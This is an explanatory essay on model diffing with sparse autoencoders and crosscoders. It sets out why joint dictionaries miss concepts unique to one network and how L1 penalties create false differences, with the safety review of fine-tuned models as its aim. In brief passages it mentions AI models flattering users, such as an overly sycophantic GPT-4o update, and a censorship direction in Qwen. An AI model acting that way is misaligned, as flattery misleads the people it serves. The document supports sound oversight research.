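# How methods for comparing neural networks miss concepts that only one network has

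## What does it mean for a concept to belong to only one model?

Model diffing compares the internal workings or outputs of two neural networks to find how they differ. Most current work compares large language models, the networks behind chat assistants. The name comes from software, where a "diff" lists the lines that changed between two versions of a program so that a reviewer can skip the rest. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) credits a team at OpenAI with first setting out the idea in 2018. The hope was that a safety review could focus on how a new model had changed from one already in use.

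A computer can compare two programs exactly by matching their text line by line. Neural networks have no lines to match, so a researcher has to choose what counts as a part of a network and then decide when a part of one network is the same as a part of another. A wrong decision can hide the change the researcher is looking for. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) argue that one established method is prone to this mistake because its training favours concepts that both models share over concepts that only one has.

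### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The list has one number per neuron, often a few thousand in all. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) treats a layer's activations as a table with one row per input and one column per neuron. Comparing the insides of two models usually starts with one such table from each model, for the same inputs.

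A single column often has no single meaning, since many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for directions, which are fixed patterns of higher and lower values across all the neurons at once. The linear representation hypothesis holds that a model represents a concept as such a direction. A concept here is a property of the input or of the model's behaviour, for example that the text is in French, or that the answer will be a refusal. If the hypothesis holds, the activations h for a token are roughly a weighted sum:

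h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Each d is the direction of one concept, and each z is how strongly that concept is present. Researchers can measure a concept by projecting h onto its direction. They can also add more of the direction to the activations while the model is writing and see how the text changes, which is called steering. In a well-known case, turning up a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet made the model write about the bridge.

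*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, that models represent every concept as a direction, from a weak version, that they represent some concepts that way. The strong version has counterexamples. Some language models arrange the days of the week around a circle, which no single direction captures. The weak version has plenty of support, but whether a concept shows up as a direction can depend on how the researcher defines it. The survey describes an experiment on a small network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers that look for one direction, told black stones from white ones with only 62 to 75% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 99% when the experimenters labeled the stones "my stone" and "your stone" instead, which showed that the network already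 contained the information the first probes had missed.

A model may also represent more concepts than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest possible example, which stores two concepts in a single number. Each concept is 1 when present and 0 when absent, and the stored number is the first minus the second. A positive value means the first concept is present, a negative value means the second is, and zero means neither is. The scheme fails only when both are present, because they cancel out to zero. If each concept appears independently on one input in a hundred, both appear together on one input in ten thousand.

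Recovering the two concepts, however, takes a nonlinear step that keeps the positive part for one and the negative part for the other. The best linear readout explains only half of the variation in either concept, no matter how rare the concepts are. A linear probe can therefore score badly on a concept that the model stores almost perfectly, so Shi and colleagues warn against treating a low probe score as proof that the model lacks the concept.

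### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers usually have no list of a model's concepts to begin with, so they need a tool that proposes directions on its own. The standard one is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, smaller network that rewrites each h as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Each entry, or latent, has an activation strength on every input and a fixed direction that it writes. In the basic version that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe, training minimises the following loss, averaged over activations from a large body of text:

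‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + |z₃| + …)

Here ĥ is the reconstruction, the sum of the active latents' directions weighted by their strengths. The left-hand term measures how far ĥ is from the real activations. The other term penalizes activity, with a weight set by λ, and so pushes most strengths to zero on any given input. Researchers usually fix the length of every direction at one. Otherwise, training could shrink all the strengths and lengthen the directions to match, which would lower the penalty without making the description any sparser.

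A large number of SAE latents does not by itself establish that a model has a large number of concepts. Researchers extracted millions of latents from Claude 3 Sonnet, and *Representational Capacity* (2026) treats this as direct evidence of superposition, since the model has far fewer dimensions than that. Shi and colleagues describe a test that weakens this inference. Their artificial data had exactly two underlying features in 100 dimensions, yet a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents reached a lower loss than the best dictionary of two, across a range of values of λ.

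A latent can also fail to activate where its concept is present. In Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, one latent activates on words that begin with S but not on the word "short", where a more specific latent activates instead. The latents an SAE learns also depend on the random starting point of its training. In a control experiment reported by Shi and colleagues, 94% of the latents in one dictionary had a close match in a second dictionary trained from a different start, and the other 6% had none. So if a researcher trains a separate SAE on each of two models and compares their latents, some of the differences will come from the SAEs rather than the models.

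### Why researchers compare models, and how

A base model comes from the first and usually longest stage of training, in which the network learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. Developers then train it further on conversations or narrower tasks to produce a fine-tuned model, such as a chat assistant. Barez and colleagues point out that many worrying behaviours, including flattering the user, arise during fine-tuning. Researchers therefore often want to compare a model before and after fine-tuning.

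A base model and its fine-tuned version are the easiest pair to compare. Lindsey and colleagues cite work in which SAEs trained on a base model largely carried over to the fine-tuned version, which suggests that fine-tuning makes a small set of changes and leaves the rest of the model mostly the same. Models from different developers are harder to compare because their layers may differ in width, and there is no reason for neuron 700 in one to correspond to neuron 700 in the other.

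Behavioural tests can miss a problem that nobody thought to test for. Jiralerspong and Bricken want model diffing to help find such problems, and they suggest that it might have caught the overly flattering update to OpenAI's GPT-4o before its public release in April 2025. Some diffing methods need only the models' outputs. *Diff Mining* (2026), for instance, uses small shifts in the scores that two models assign to each possible next token. These shifts can reveal a change even on text unrelated to that change.

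Three families of methods compare the internals of two networks. Joint dictionaries, chiefly the crosscoder, are sparse autoencoders trained on two models at once. Each latent has one activation strength, shared by both models, and a separate direction for each model. If a latent's direction has almost no length in one model, researchers label that latent exclusive to the other. Similarity scores such as centered kernel alignment (CKA) reduce the two models' activations to one number, from 0 to 1, that measures how similarly the models arrange the same inputs. Model stitching feeds the first layers of one model into the last layers of another through a small trained map and measures how well the joined network works.

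Any comparison of two networks deliberately ignores some differences. Reordering the neurons or rotating the whole activation space changes the activation values but can leave the information intact, so researchers often want a measure that gives the same result before and after. Klabunde and colleagues caution that a high score need not mean that two models are alike, because the measure may ignore changes that matter for the representations being compared.

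### Three meanings of "unique"

Suppose two chat models, A and B, are asked about a protest that a government does not want discussed. A declines or repeats the official account, while B answers directly. A researcher then finds a direction in A that represents this censorship rule. It is active on such questions, and steering with it changes A's answers. Jiralerspong and Bricken found a direction of this kind in the Chinese model Qwen3-8B when they compared it with Meta's Llama. Calling the rule "unique to A" could mean any of three things.

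It could mean that B has no direction for the rule at all. This meaning fits the word "exclusive" best, but it is the hardest to establish, because the evidence for it is a failure to find such a direction. When Jiralerspong and Bricken call a latent exclusive, they mean that the other model has no direct linear counterpart to that direction, and they say explicitly that the other model may still have the concept. B may well be able to explain what political censorship is and which governments practise it. It may hold that information across several directions, on a curve, or in a form that only a nonlinear readout recovers, like the two concepts packed into one number.

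Both models may also have the direction but activate it on different inputs. It might be active in both when a news story describes a censor at work, but only in A when a user asks about the protest. In that case, nothing is missing from B's dictionary. Fine-tuning can plausibly produce this difference. Lindsey and colleagues describe a simple way to look for it, which is to apply the base model's SAE to both models and find which latents are active in only one of them on a given prompt. This shows when the fine-tuned model uses existing concepts in new contexts.

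In the remaining case, both models have the direction and the same questions activate it, but it affects the answer only in A. B still answers even though it represents the fact that some governments censor the topic. Comparing activation patterns on this direction will not distinguish the models. The researcher has to intervene, by steering with the direction or removing it, and see whether the output changes.

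Shi and colleagues call this the gap between existence and use, and it can be wide. In one result they cite, suitable networks with random weights already contain readable signals for every "both of these are true" combination of their inputs, although no training has taught the networks to use them. Lindsey and colleagues may have seen a difference in use in a real model. When they compared Claude 3 Sonnet with its base model, a few thousand of the shared latents had directions that barely agreed or even opposed each other. They suspected that the fine-tuned model was using an old concept in a new way, but did not follow it up.

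Klabunde and colleagues reason that if two models give different outputs, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final classification step accounts for the whole difference. But that layer may not be the one the researcher chose to compare. Two models can also behave alike and still have quite different internal representations.

### Two ways for a comparison to be wrong

A comparison can err in two directions. A false equivalence treats two models as the same where they differ. A false difference treats a concept as exclusive to one model when both have it. With the censorship rule as the concept, and "has" in the plain sense of having a direction for it, the possibilities are these:

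| What is true | The comparison labels the rule "shared" | The comparison labels the rule "exclusive to A" |
|---|---|---|
| Only A has a direction for the rule | False equivalence: the reviewer never looks at the rule | Correct |
| Both A and B have a direction for the rule | Correct | False difference: the reviewer investigates a contrast that does not exist |

The lack of a finding also belongs in the table. If the dictionary has no latent for the rule, and the reviewer concludes from the missing finding that the models match, the result is still a false equivalence.

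Fine-tuning can create false differences between models by rotating the direction of an existing concept. Barez and colleagues write that dictionary methods cannot currently distinguish a rotated concept from a new one, and they advise treating any claim that a latent is exclusive to one model as a hypothesis.

A label can also be right about directions and still mislead. If A and B both have the direction but only A censors the protest, "shared" is the correct label, but a reviewer could wrongly take it to mean that the models treat the protest alike.

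For safety work, Jiralerspong and Bricken consider missing a difference worse than raising a false alarm, because further tests, such as steering, can rule out a false alarm but are never run on a difference that was missed. That seems right as long as there are few enough flagged differences to check. In the Claude 3 Sonnet comparison, each model had between four and five thousand exclusive latents, and Lindsey and colleagues could not readily interpret most of them.

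## Why does a dictionary trained on two models favour what they share?

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model, and only about 1% of the latents were exclusive to one model. Fine-tuning probably leaves most of a model's concepts in place. But crosscoder training also rewards latents that serve both models, so a low count of exclusive latents can come from the method as well as from the models.

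### The crosscoder and its loss

A researcher runs the same text through models A and B and records each model's activations at a chosen layer, h_A and h_B, for every token. The crosscoder's encoder multiplies each set of activations by its own matrix of learned weights, adds the results together with a constant, and sets anything negative to zero. The output is a single list of activation strengths, z₁, z₂, z₃ and so on, which serves both models. The decoder then rebuilds each model's activations from that model's own directions. With a for the directions in model A and b for those in model B, and leaving out a constant term, the reconstructions are:

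ĥ_A = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + z₃a₃ + …

ĥ_B = z₁b₁ + z₂b₂ + z₃b₃ + …

The dictionary has separate weights for each model, so the two layers can differ in width, and a concept can have unrelated directions in A and B. One latent can represent a concept in both models as long as the concept appears on the same inputs in both.

Training minimises the reconstruction error in each model plus a penalty on activity:

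‖h_A − ĥ_A‖² + ‖h_B − ĥ_B‖² + λ[z₁(‖a₁‖ + ‖b₁‖) + z₂(‖a₂‖ + ‖b₂‖) + …]

The double bars stand for length. Unlike an ordinary SAE, a crosscoder does not fix these lengths, because they show how much a latent contributes to each model. The penalty multiplies each strength by the lengths so that training cannot lower it just by shrinking the strengths and increasing the lengths to compensate.

Adding the two lengths is a deliberate choice. A designer could instead join a and b into one vector and use its length, √(‖a‖² + ‖b‖²). Suppose a latent has length 1 in A and a leftover length of 0.1 in B. The leftover raises the penalty for using the latent by 10% when the lengths are added, but by only 0.5% under the square root, so training does little to remove it. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (2025) that the square-root version does not produce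 exclusive latents. Lindsey and colleagues still prefer it when exclusive latents aren't needed, because it gets a lower reconstruction error for the same number of active latents.

To decide which model a latent belongs to, researchers compute its relative decoder norm:

R = ‖a‖ / (‖a‖ + ‖b‖)

A value near 1 marks the latent as exclusive to A, a value near 0 as exclusive to B, and a value near 0.5 as shared. In comparisons of a base model with its fine-tuned version, the values tend to form three clear clusters at those points.

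Papers define exclusive latents differently, so their counts are not directly comparable. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues call a latent exclusive when R is above 0.95 or below 0.05, which means that the shorter direction is less than a nineteenth as long as the other. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) divide the difference between the lengths by the longer one instead of by the sum, then rescale the result to run from 0 to 1. Their cutoff of 0.9 admits a latent whose shorter direction is a fifth as long as the other, although that latent's R would be only 0.83.

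### What a place in the dictionary is worth

If a latent for some concept removes an amount g of squared error from one model and adds c to the penalty, a latent that does this in both models removes 2g and adds 2c, because the penalty sums the lengths of both directions. The shared latent therefore has a net benefit of 2(g − c), compared with g − c for an equally strong exclusive latent. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues make this argument. The factor of two does no harm when the dictionary has room to spare, since any latent with g above c is worth including, but when room is short, the shared latent is chosen over the exclusive one.

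This can go wrong, for example, when a dictionary has room for only two latents but there are three concepts to represent: S1 and S2, which both models share, and E, which only model A has. The numbers are the variance each concept explains, which is the squared error that a latent for it would remove. To keep the sums simple, we assume that the concepts' contributions add up without overlapping, and we ignore the penalty.

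| Concept | Gain in model A | Gain in model B | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| S2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| E | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |

The two latents are best used for S1 and S2, so E gets none. Yet E explains more variance in model A than S2 does, so an SAE with two latents trained on A alone would have learned S1 and E. More generally, an exclusive concept displaces a shared one only if it explains more than twice as much variance in its own model as the shared concept explains in each model.

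Training worked as intended here, because leaving out E adds only 1.0 unit of error, while leaving out S2 would have added 1.2. But the loss measures error in both models, and a safety reviewer wants to know which concepts A has that B lacks. If E is the censorship rule, the reviewer sees two shared latents and no exclusive ones, and may conclude that the models match.

The comparison with a separate SAE is a little unfair to the crosscoder, though. Two separate SAEs with two latents each have four latents between them. The one trained on A would learn S1 and E, and the one trained on B would learn S1 and S2, so S1 would take up two of the four latents and A's version of S2 would be missed. A crosscoder with four latents would cover all three concepts with one latent to spare. Lindsey and colleagues saw this benefit when they compared the layers of a single 18-layer model. With the same total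 number of latents, one crosscoder reached a much lower loss than 18 separate SAEs, although it needed about twice the computing to match them at a given loss. Sharing therefore frees latents that exclusive concepts could use, and the preference for shared concepts crowds out exclusive ones when the dictionary is still too small even with those latents freed.

The scale of the activations also matters. If model A's activations are larger, so that each concept explains twice as much variance there, the total gains become 3.0 for S1, 1.8 for S2 and 2.0 for E, and E takes S2's place in the dictionary. Which differences a crosscoder finds can therefore depend on how the researcher rescales the two models' activations before training.

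### BatchTopK keeps the preference

Many recent crosscoders drop the penalty and limit the number of active latents directly. BatchTopK, the usual method, takes a batch of inputs and keeps only the highest-scoring activations across the whole batch, setting the rest to zero. As Minder and colleagues describe the crosscoder version, the score is the activation strength times the summed lengths of the latent's two directions:

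score = z(‖a‖ + ‖b‖)

Suppose one place is left. A shared latent has length 1 in both models and a strength of 0.6, while an exclusive latent has length 1 in A and a strength of 1.0. Their scores are 1.2 and 1.0, so the shared latent gets the place. Assuming again that directions do not overlap, the shared latent removes 0.6² = 0.36 units of squared error from each model, or 0.72 in total, while the exclusive one would remove 1.0. The rule therefore favours sharing even more than the reconstruction error does. An exclusive latent has to be twice as strong as a shared one to be chosen, although it would remove more error once it was about 1.4 times as strong.

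The reconstruction error still covers both models, so the competition for room in the dictionary remains. Jiralerspong and Bricken, who used BatchTopK, describe standard crosscoders as inherently favouring shared latents. In their comparison of Llama with Qwen, hardly any latent had a length of exactly zero in either model. The 500 latents that leaned furthest towards Llama had an average R of only 0.89, which is below the 0.95 cutoff for counting as exclusive. For the 500 that leaned furthest towards Qwen, the average was 0.17. This is weaker evidence of a bias than it looks, because BatchTopK does not penalise length directly, so training may have had no reason to remove a small leftover length.

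Minder and colleagues view BatchTopK more favourably. They compared the base and chat versions of Gemma-2-2B using 3,176 latents from each type of crosscoder, and more of the BatchTopK latents were truly specific to the chat model. This comparison tests whether latents labelled exclusive really are exclusive. Even when every such label is correct, the dictionary can still lack latents for some of the concepts that only one model has.

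Another of their experiments bears more directly on what the dictionary leaves out. They put the base model's activations into the middle of the chat model and measured how far its next-token predictions moved from their usual values. Substituting the crosscoder's reconstruction of the chat activations for its reconstruction of the base activations closed 59% of that gap over full responses. Substituting only the part of the chat activations that the crosscoder had failed to reconstruct closed slightly more. This held for both types of crosscoder. Over the first nine tokens, substituting the reconstruction closed 78% of the gap, and substituting the unreconstructed part closed less than half as much. Much of the difference in behaviour over longer responses therefore lay outside the dictionary. Some of that difference may have come from exclusive concepts that got no latent, but shared concepts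 that the crosscoder reconstructed badly would have the same effect.

### Exclusive latents that activate too often

An unexpected result in real models led Mishra-Sharma and colleagues to the capacity argument. When they compared a smaller model similar to Claude 3 Sonnet with a version fine-tuned only to be helpful, the exclusive latents activated about ten times as often as the shared ones, and many responded to seemingly unrelated contexts.

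To find out why, the researchers built artificial activations from concepts they had chosen. The first setting had 300 shared concepts and 75 exclusive to each model, 450 in all, and the crosscoder had 4,096 latents. Shared and exclusive latents activated about equally often. The second setting had 500 shared concepts and 100 exclusive to each model, 700 in all, but the crosscoder had only 1,024 latents. The exclusive latents then activated more often than the shared ones, as in the real models. The researchers conclude that when latents are scarce, an exclusive latent has to carry more information to be learned. They expect latents to be scarce for real models too, since even their largest SAEs fall far short of covering everything a model represents.

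The experiment supports that explanation but does not settle it. The number of concepts changed along with the size of the dictionary, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of a shortage of latents. There were also still 1,024 latents for 700 concepts, enough for each to have its own. Dictionaries often use several latents for one concept, which may be why the shortage starts early. The toy results also show how often the latents activate, but not how many exclusive concepts went missing, which a reviewer would most want to know. The researchers' remedy provides better support. They designated a small set of shared latents with a lower penalty, which made the exclusive latents in real models less active and easier to interpret.

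Extending the earlier example shows how exclusive concepts can end up sharing one latent. Suppose that A has two exclusive concepts worth 0.7 each, which never occur on the same input. A latent for either one would remove less error than a latent for S2, which is worth 1.2. Suppose also that the two concepts' directions are close, with a cosine similarity of 0.8 (1 means that two directions coincide and 0 that they are at right angles). A single latent pointing halfway between them then removes 1.26 units of error, more than the latent for S2. It activates whenever either concept is present, so it is active more often than a latent for one of them would be.

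A latent that stands for several concepts is hard to interpret with the usual method, which is to collect the passages on which the latent is most active and look for what they have in common. The passages may have no common theme, and any description broad enough to fit them all will also fit a great deal of other text. Alternatively, the passages may all come from just one of the concepts, which hides the rest. Steering with the latent does not separate the concepts either, because it affects them all at once.

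In a safety review, this can have the same effect as a missing latent. The crosscoder has represented the difference and labelled it correctly, but a reviewer who cannot tell what the latent means will probably set it aside.

The shortage of room does not explain everything that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues saw. In their real comparisons, each model had almost the same number of exclusive latents, and the readable ones were similar across the two models. The toy model did not reproduce this. When they gave one artificial model more exclusive concepts than the other, the crosscoder correctly found more in that model. They also tried training without chat transcripts to check whether the mix of text was responsible. The number of exclusive latents fell by about 20% but stayed balanced between the models.

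In artificial data, the symmetry appeared only under a different meaning of "exclusive". Both models had the same pool of concepts, but how often a concept was active in both at once varied from concept to concept. Concepts that were rarely active in both at once produced pairs of exclusive latents, one for each model. The crosscoder gives each latent a single activation strength for both models, so it cannot easily use one latent for a concept that the models apply to different inputs. Some exclusive latents in real models may therefore represent concepts that both models have but activate on different inputs.

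### Dictionaries for more than two models

A crosscoder can be trained on more than two models. Each additional model adds one reconstruction error and one set of directions to the loss, so the advantage of sharing grows. With three models, S2 in the earlier example gains 1.8 in total, while E still gains 1.0. In general, to be favoured over a fully shared concept when there are n models, an exclusive concept has to explain more than n times as much variance in its own model as the shared concept explains in each.

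In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) trained crosscoders with 16,384 latents on three checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different points in its training) at once. The relative decoder norm doesn't measure what a latent is used for, which makes it hard to pick out the latents that matter for a particular task, in this case grammar. They therefore introduced a measure based on each latent's effect on that task. They estimated how much the model's preference for the right verb form would weaken if they switched a latent off, then calculated each checkpoint's share of the total effect. In Pythia-1B, a small open language model, a latent for nouns made of several words had all of its effect in the checkpoint saved after 4 billion tokens of training, while a latent for prepositions had 99% of its effect in the one saved after 286 billion.

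Lindsey and colleagues also found differences with a larger joint dictionary, trained on ten layers from each of three models of different sizes. They grouped the latents by the layers and models in which their directions were long. The early layers of all three models fell into one group and the late layers into another, but the middle layers of the smallest model were grouped separately from those of the two larger models.

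So joint dictionaries for several models can still capture some differences between them. But neither experiment had a known list of differences to check against, so both could have missed many.

### Universal sparse autoencoders

In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) explicitly set out to find what models share. They trained one dictionary of 6,144 latents on three vision models: DINOv2, which learns from images without labels; SigLIP, which learns to match images with captions; and a vision transformer (ViT) trained to classify images.

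A crosscoder encodes the activations of all the models together. Here, each training step picks one model at random and encodes only that model's activations as a list of latent strengths. Each model's decoder then reconstructs that model's activations from the list, and the training loss is the sum of the errors. If the step picks SigLIP, for example, the latents that SigLIP's activations switch on must also reconstruct the activations of DINOv2 and the ViT.

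This cross-reconstruction favours shared concepts more strongly than a crosscoder does. With three models, there are nine combinations of a model that is read and a model that is rebuilt. A latent for a concept that all three share helps in all nine, while a latent for a concept that only DINOv2 has helps only when DINOv2 is rebuilt from its own activations, unless the other models contain something that predicts the concept. On the rough accounting above, an exclusive concept would have to be nine times as strong as a fully shared one to compete with it. Thasarathan and colleagues say that their training selects for concepts that all the models represent well, and that a separately trained SAE is not under this pressure.

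Thasarathan and colleagues also trained a separate SAE on each model and paired its latents one to one with those of the joint dictionary. With a match defined as a cosine similarity above 0.5, 38% of the joint dictionary's latents had a match in the ViT's SAE, 26% in DINOv2's and 23% in SigLIP's. Random directions gave no matches. They interpret the low overlap as a sign that joint training finds concepts that separate training may not. But the overlap would also be low if joint training had missed concepts that the separate SAEs found.

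Some of the mismatch must also come from ordinary variation between training runs, and a comparison with random directions doesn't show how much. The right baseline would be a second SAE trained on the same vision model from a different starting point and matched in the same way. Thasarathan and colleagues do not report one.

Results from language models are mixed. In Shi and colleagues' control experiment, 94% of latents had a close match in a second dictionary for the same model. If vision models behaved like that, most of the mismatch would be due to joint training. But *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Paulo and Belrose as showing that separately trained SAEs differ in most of their latents even when only the random start differs. The paper also compares two SAEs trained on the same Qwen3 model from different starts, pairing each latent with the one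 in the other SAE whose activations it tracked most closely. The median correlation was 0.77, compared with 0.45 between SAEs trained on different models. That gap suggests that changing the model adds to the variation between runs, but it comes from a single pair of runs, and it measures when latents activate, while the vision result compares their directions. It therefore cannot be subtracted from the 38%, 26% and 23%, and those figures do not show how many concepts the joint dictionary lost.

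The universal dictionary did contain concepts that belonged to a single model. Thasarathan and colleagues scored each latent by how evenly its activations were spread over the three models, from 0 when only one model activated it to 1 when all three activated it equally often. More than a thousand latents scored at or near 1. The scores had a second peak around 0.6, which is about the score of a latent that two models use equally and the third does not use.

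Few latents scored below 0.2, but some of those are convincing examples of concepts that only one model has. Several active only in DINOv2 responded to lines converging towards a vanishing point, to tilted views or to the top faces of boxes, which fits a training method that rewards recognising a scene from different views. One of SigLIP's responded both to star shapes and to the printed word "star", as one might expect of a model trained on captions. The dictionary can therefore learn some exclusive concepts even under strong pressure to share. Their small number is harder to interpret, because the models may really share most of their concepts, but the training would favour shared ones even if they did not.

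### Does a shared dictionary lose anything?

Ognev and colleagues give the strongest evidence that a shared dictionary may lose very little. Their SharedSAE is a single dictionary of 32,768 latents for four small language models: Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3. For each piece of text, it combines the four models' scores for each latent to choose which 128 should be active. It rescales the scores first, because Gemma's activations are so large that they would otherwise supply 93% of the total. In half of the training steps, it uses the scores of only one randomly chosen model, so that the dictionary also works when only one model is available. Each model's latent strengths have to reconstruct both its own activations and those of the other three models.

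When latents were selected separately for each model, the dictionary explained an average of 80.3% of the variance in the models' activations, compared with 83.1% for separate SAEs. This small gap makes it unlikely that sharing a dictionary loses a large part of each model. But a rare or weak concept, such as a censorship rule that matters on one question in a hundred thousand, could disappear without much effect on an average over all text.

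Latents exclusive to one model were very rare. SharedSAE fixes every direction at the same length, so the relative decoder norm can't identify them. Ognev and colleagues instead looked at which models selected each latent. On a sample of 20,000 tokens, 1,397 latents seemed to belong to one model. On 100,000 tokens, only 305 of those still did, while 497 turned out to be shared and 593 were active too rarely to classify.

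Ognev and colleagues then took the 66 single-model latents that showed the least sign of being shared and measured how strongly each model responded to them before any selection took place. Only one model responded to 24 of these latents, or 0.07% of the dictionary, and for 21 of them that model was Gemma. This check removed many false differences that a quicker count would have included, but it could not recover a concept for which the dictionary never formed a latent. The cross-reconstruction in the loss again makes it hard for the dictionary to form latents for concepts that only one model has.

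They also ran a test with known answers, planting 512 concepts in artificial data and generating three synthetic models of different widths from them, repeated with five random seeds. If forcing the models to share one set of latents did harm, they reasoned, the shared dictionary should recover fewer planted concepts than separate SAEs whose latents could be matched freely afterwards. It recovered them just as well, and pooling the models even helped, most of all for the narrowest one.

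This result is evidence against the view that sharing always causes some loss, but it does not cover exclusive concepts. The description of the test mentions no concept that any of the three models lacks. When every model has every concept, sharing multiplies all the gains by the same amount and leaves their order unchanged, so the capacity argument predicts no loss either. Testing the preference for shared concepts requires planting concepts that one model lacks, preferably with a dictionary too small to hold every concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken ran a test of that kind, in which crosscoders consistently learned the exclusive concepts later than the shared ones.

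## When do joint dictionaries report differences that do not exist?

The original type of crosscoder lists many differences that do not exist, although a preference for shared concepts should also make it miss real ones. Minder and colleagues trained one on the base and chat versions of Gemma-2-2B, and 3,176 of its latents appeared exclusive to the chat model. About two thirds of these represented something also present in the base model's activations.

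The false differences came from the L1 penalty on activity, which adds up the strengths without squaring them. This penalty can shrink a direction to zero, which Minder and colleagues call Complete Shrinkage, or split one shared concept between two latents, which they call Latent Decoupling.

### Complete Shrinkage

An L1 penalty makes every direction somewhat shorter than it should be, and it can remove a short one altogether. The simplest case is a single latent that is active at strength 1. Let t be the true size of the concept's contribution to one model's activations, and d the length of the latent's direction in that model. Training then minimises:

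(t − d)² + λd

The squared term is the reconstruction error and λd is the penalty. The minimum is at d = t − λ/2, or at d = 0 if that value is negative, because a length cannot be negative. Large and small contributions therefore lose the same amount.

Suppose λ is 0.5 and a concept contributes 1.0 in the chat model but only 0.2 in the base model. Its length in the chat model becomes 0.75. In the base model the formula gives −0.05, so the length becomes 0. The relative decoder norm should have been 1.0/1.2, or 0.83, which is below the 0.95 cutoff for an exclusive latent. Instead it is exactly 1, so the concept looks exclusive to the chat model. The base model's activations still contain the 0.2, but it becomes part of the reconstruction error.

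Joint dictionaries are most likely to report a false difference when a shared concept is much weaker in one model. Minder and colleagues observed that Gemma's chat model has larger activations than its base model, even for concepts that both share. This may partly explain why their crosscoder labelled 3,176 latents as exclusive to the chat model but only 1,437 as exclusive to the base model.

### Latent Decoupling

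In Latent Decoupling, the crosscoder reconstructs the concept in both models but uses different latents to do so. Minder and colleagues illustrate this with a concept that has the same direction in both models and is active on overlapping sets of inputs. Suppose the concept is refusal. Both models represent it when a character in a story turns down a request. Only the chat model represents it when a user asks for dangerous instructions, and only the base model does when a legal notice disclaims responsibility.

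An accurate dictionary would have three latents for this, but two are enough to reconstruct both models perfectly:

| Where refusal is active | Accurate dictionary | Decoupled dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| In both models (the story) | Shared latent | Chat latent and base latent together |
| Only in the chat model (the user's request) | Chat latent | Chat latent |
| Only in the base model (the legal notice) | Base latent | Base latent |

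The penalty is also the same for both dictionaries. If refusal has strength 1 and its direction has length 1 in each model, the penalty on the story is λ(1 + 1) for the shared latent and λ(1 + 0) + λ(0 + 1) for the chat and base latents together. The decoupled dictionary also uses one fewer latent, so a shortage of latents can favour a false exclusive concept in this case, although it can crowd out real ones in others.

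### Latent Scaling

Minder and colleagues developed a test, Latent Scaling, to find out whether a latent that looks exclusive to the chat model really is. It takes the latent's direction in the chat model, d, and its strength on each input, z(x), and finds the multiple β of the latent that best fits the base model's activations. That means choosing β to minimise this sum over a large sample of text:

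Σ ‖β z(x) d − h_base(x)‖²

This is an ordinary least-squares problem. If d has length 1, the solution is:

β_base = Σ z(x) (d · h_base(x)) / Σ z(x)²

The product d · h_base(x) measures how much of the direction d is present in the base model's activations on input x. The same calculation with the chat model's activations gives β_chat. The ratio β_base/β_chat is near 0 if the latent is specific to the chat model and near 1 if the concept is equally present in both models.

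For example, suppose a latent has strength 1 on ten inputs, and the chat model's activations contain the concept at size 1 on all ten, so β_chat is 1. If the base model's activations contain the concept at size 0.2 on all ten, the ratio is 0.2. The ratio is also 0.2 if the base model's activations contain it at size 1 on two inputs and not on the other eight. A low ratio can therefore mean either that the concept is weak in the base model or that it is rarely present there.

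To find out which artifact is responsible, the researchers fit the latent separately to two parts of the activations. The error ratio uses the part that the other latents fail to reconstruct. It is high after Complete Shrinkage because the base model's share of the concept remains in the error. The reconstruction ratio uses the crosscoder's reconstruction of each model's activations. It is high after Latent Decoupling because other latents reconstruct the concept in the base model.

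A truly chat-specific latent can still have ratios somewhat above zero, because its direction may overlap with those of other concepts. Minder and colleagues therefore count a latent as chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio below 0.5.

Passing the test does not prove that the base model lacks the concept. The formula for β uses only inputs on which the latent is active, so β_base can be zero even if the base model uses the same direction on other inputs. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell a new concept from an old one that has become active on different inputs. The test also checks for the chat model's direction in the base model's activations, so it will miss the base model's version of a concept if fine-tuning has rotated the concept's direction far enough.

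### Replacing the L1 penalty with BatchTopK

BatchTopK should reduce both artifacts. It doesn't penalize length, so a contribution of length 0.2 can stay at 0.2. It also limits how many latents are active, which favors a shared latent over a decoupled pair, since on the story in the refusal example the pair counts as two active latents and the shared latent counts as one.

Minder and colleagues tested this by training both types of crosscoder on the middle layer of the two Gemma models, with 73,728 latents each and about 100 active at a time. They repeated the comparison on four other pairs of models: two pairs of base and chat Llama models, a Gemma chat model before and after medical fine-tuning, and a small Qwen reasoning model before and after further reinforcement learning. The table shows how many latents looked exclusive to the fine-tuned model and how many of those were false, meaning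 their ratio was above 0.6.

| Models compared | L1: exclusive | L1: false | BatchTopK: exclusive | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67%) | 134 | 1 (1%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (50%) | 97 | 13 (13%) |
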